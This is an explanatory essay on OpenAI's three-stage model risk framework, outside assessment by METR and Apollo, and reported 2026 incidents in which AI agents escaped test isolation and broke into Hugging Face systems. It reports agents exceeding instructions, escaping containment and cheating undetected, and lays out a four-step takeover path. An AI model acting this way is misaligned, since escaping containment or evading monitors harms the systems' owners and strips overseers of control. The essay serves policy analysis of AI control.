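*Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments; no live internet during frontier training | Containment and monitoring |
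| Internal use | The wider internet, Slack, company code and infrastructure | Alignment, system controls and real-time monitoring |
| Release | Whatever outside users connect it to | Alignment and system controls |

Containment matters most when a model is new, because OpenAI knows least about how it will behave. The company can relax containment later only if it has good evidence that the model does what people intend. Starting internal use is therefore a bigger step than it sounds, because an employee who connects a model to the company's code gives it more opportunity to cause harm than most members of the public could.

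OpenAI says the July break-in showed that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone. It has since added layers of isolation and now uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. It can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command to stop, though someone or something has to notice the problem first.

The reviews between stages would have come too late for the July and September incidents, because both happened during research. In such cases, the important decision is whether to start or continue a test or training run. OpenAI says it also evaluates protections within each stage, and its proposed safety documentation for reinforcement learning would apply when that decision is made, but OpenAI would still be judging its own work.

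Outside assessors may help, and OpenAI has agreed to let four organisations examine its systems. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. Critics doubt that the assessors will have enough access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold some information from Apollo and choose which employees Apollo speaks to.

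### What the incidents change in the threat models

The incidents partly support the existing threat models. Cybersecurity was already on the developers' lists, and the ability to break into other people's systems turned out to be dangerous. Shah and colleagues had recommended treating a model as an untrusted insider, and Clymer and colleagues had described agents doing unauthorised work on their developer's computers. The Breakthrough Journal's explanation, that training had rewarded undetected cheating, also matches flawed feedback, one of the causes in DeepMind's 2022 review.

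The thresholds did not match those threat models. None of OpenAI's cyber thresholds depended on what a model could access during a test or whether its usual safeguards were on. Autonomous replication and undermining safeguards were still Research Categories and had no thresholds.

The July break-in also fits neither of Chin's versions of loss of control, which are a sudden takeover by a single system and a gradual process involving many systems spread through society over years. At Hugging Face, many agents worked together over a short period. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, said afterwards that the field lacked good ways to understand what AI agents are doing when they act together. His team spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it considered less reliable than human researchers. Clymer and colleagues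 had advised developers not to let AI systems assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. The investigators had little choice but to use AI agents, and developers will face the same problem as agents do more of their research.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about the later steps of a takeover. Suppose a sceptic believes a takeover would require four steps: an agent exceeds its instructions, gets out of its test environment, keeps itself running where its developer can't reach it, and gains enough power to resist everyone else. If the sceptic gives each step a 10% chance, the chance of a takeover is 1 in 10,000. If the sceptic now regards the first two steps as certain, it rises to 1 in 100, even though the last two steps seem as unlikely as before. Someone who considers catastrophe the default outcome of superintelligence may learn even less from the incidents,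 because their view doesn't depend on what weaker systems do in tests.

The early steps of a takeover are enough to justify a new kind of threshold for developers, even without agreement on how a takeover might end. This threshold would apply before a test or training run begins, and would depend on both the model's capabilities and the systems it can reach. For example, a model that can break into ordinary company networks might need proven isolation and working monitors before anyone runs it with its safeguards off, even if the developer never plans to release it.
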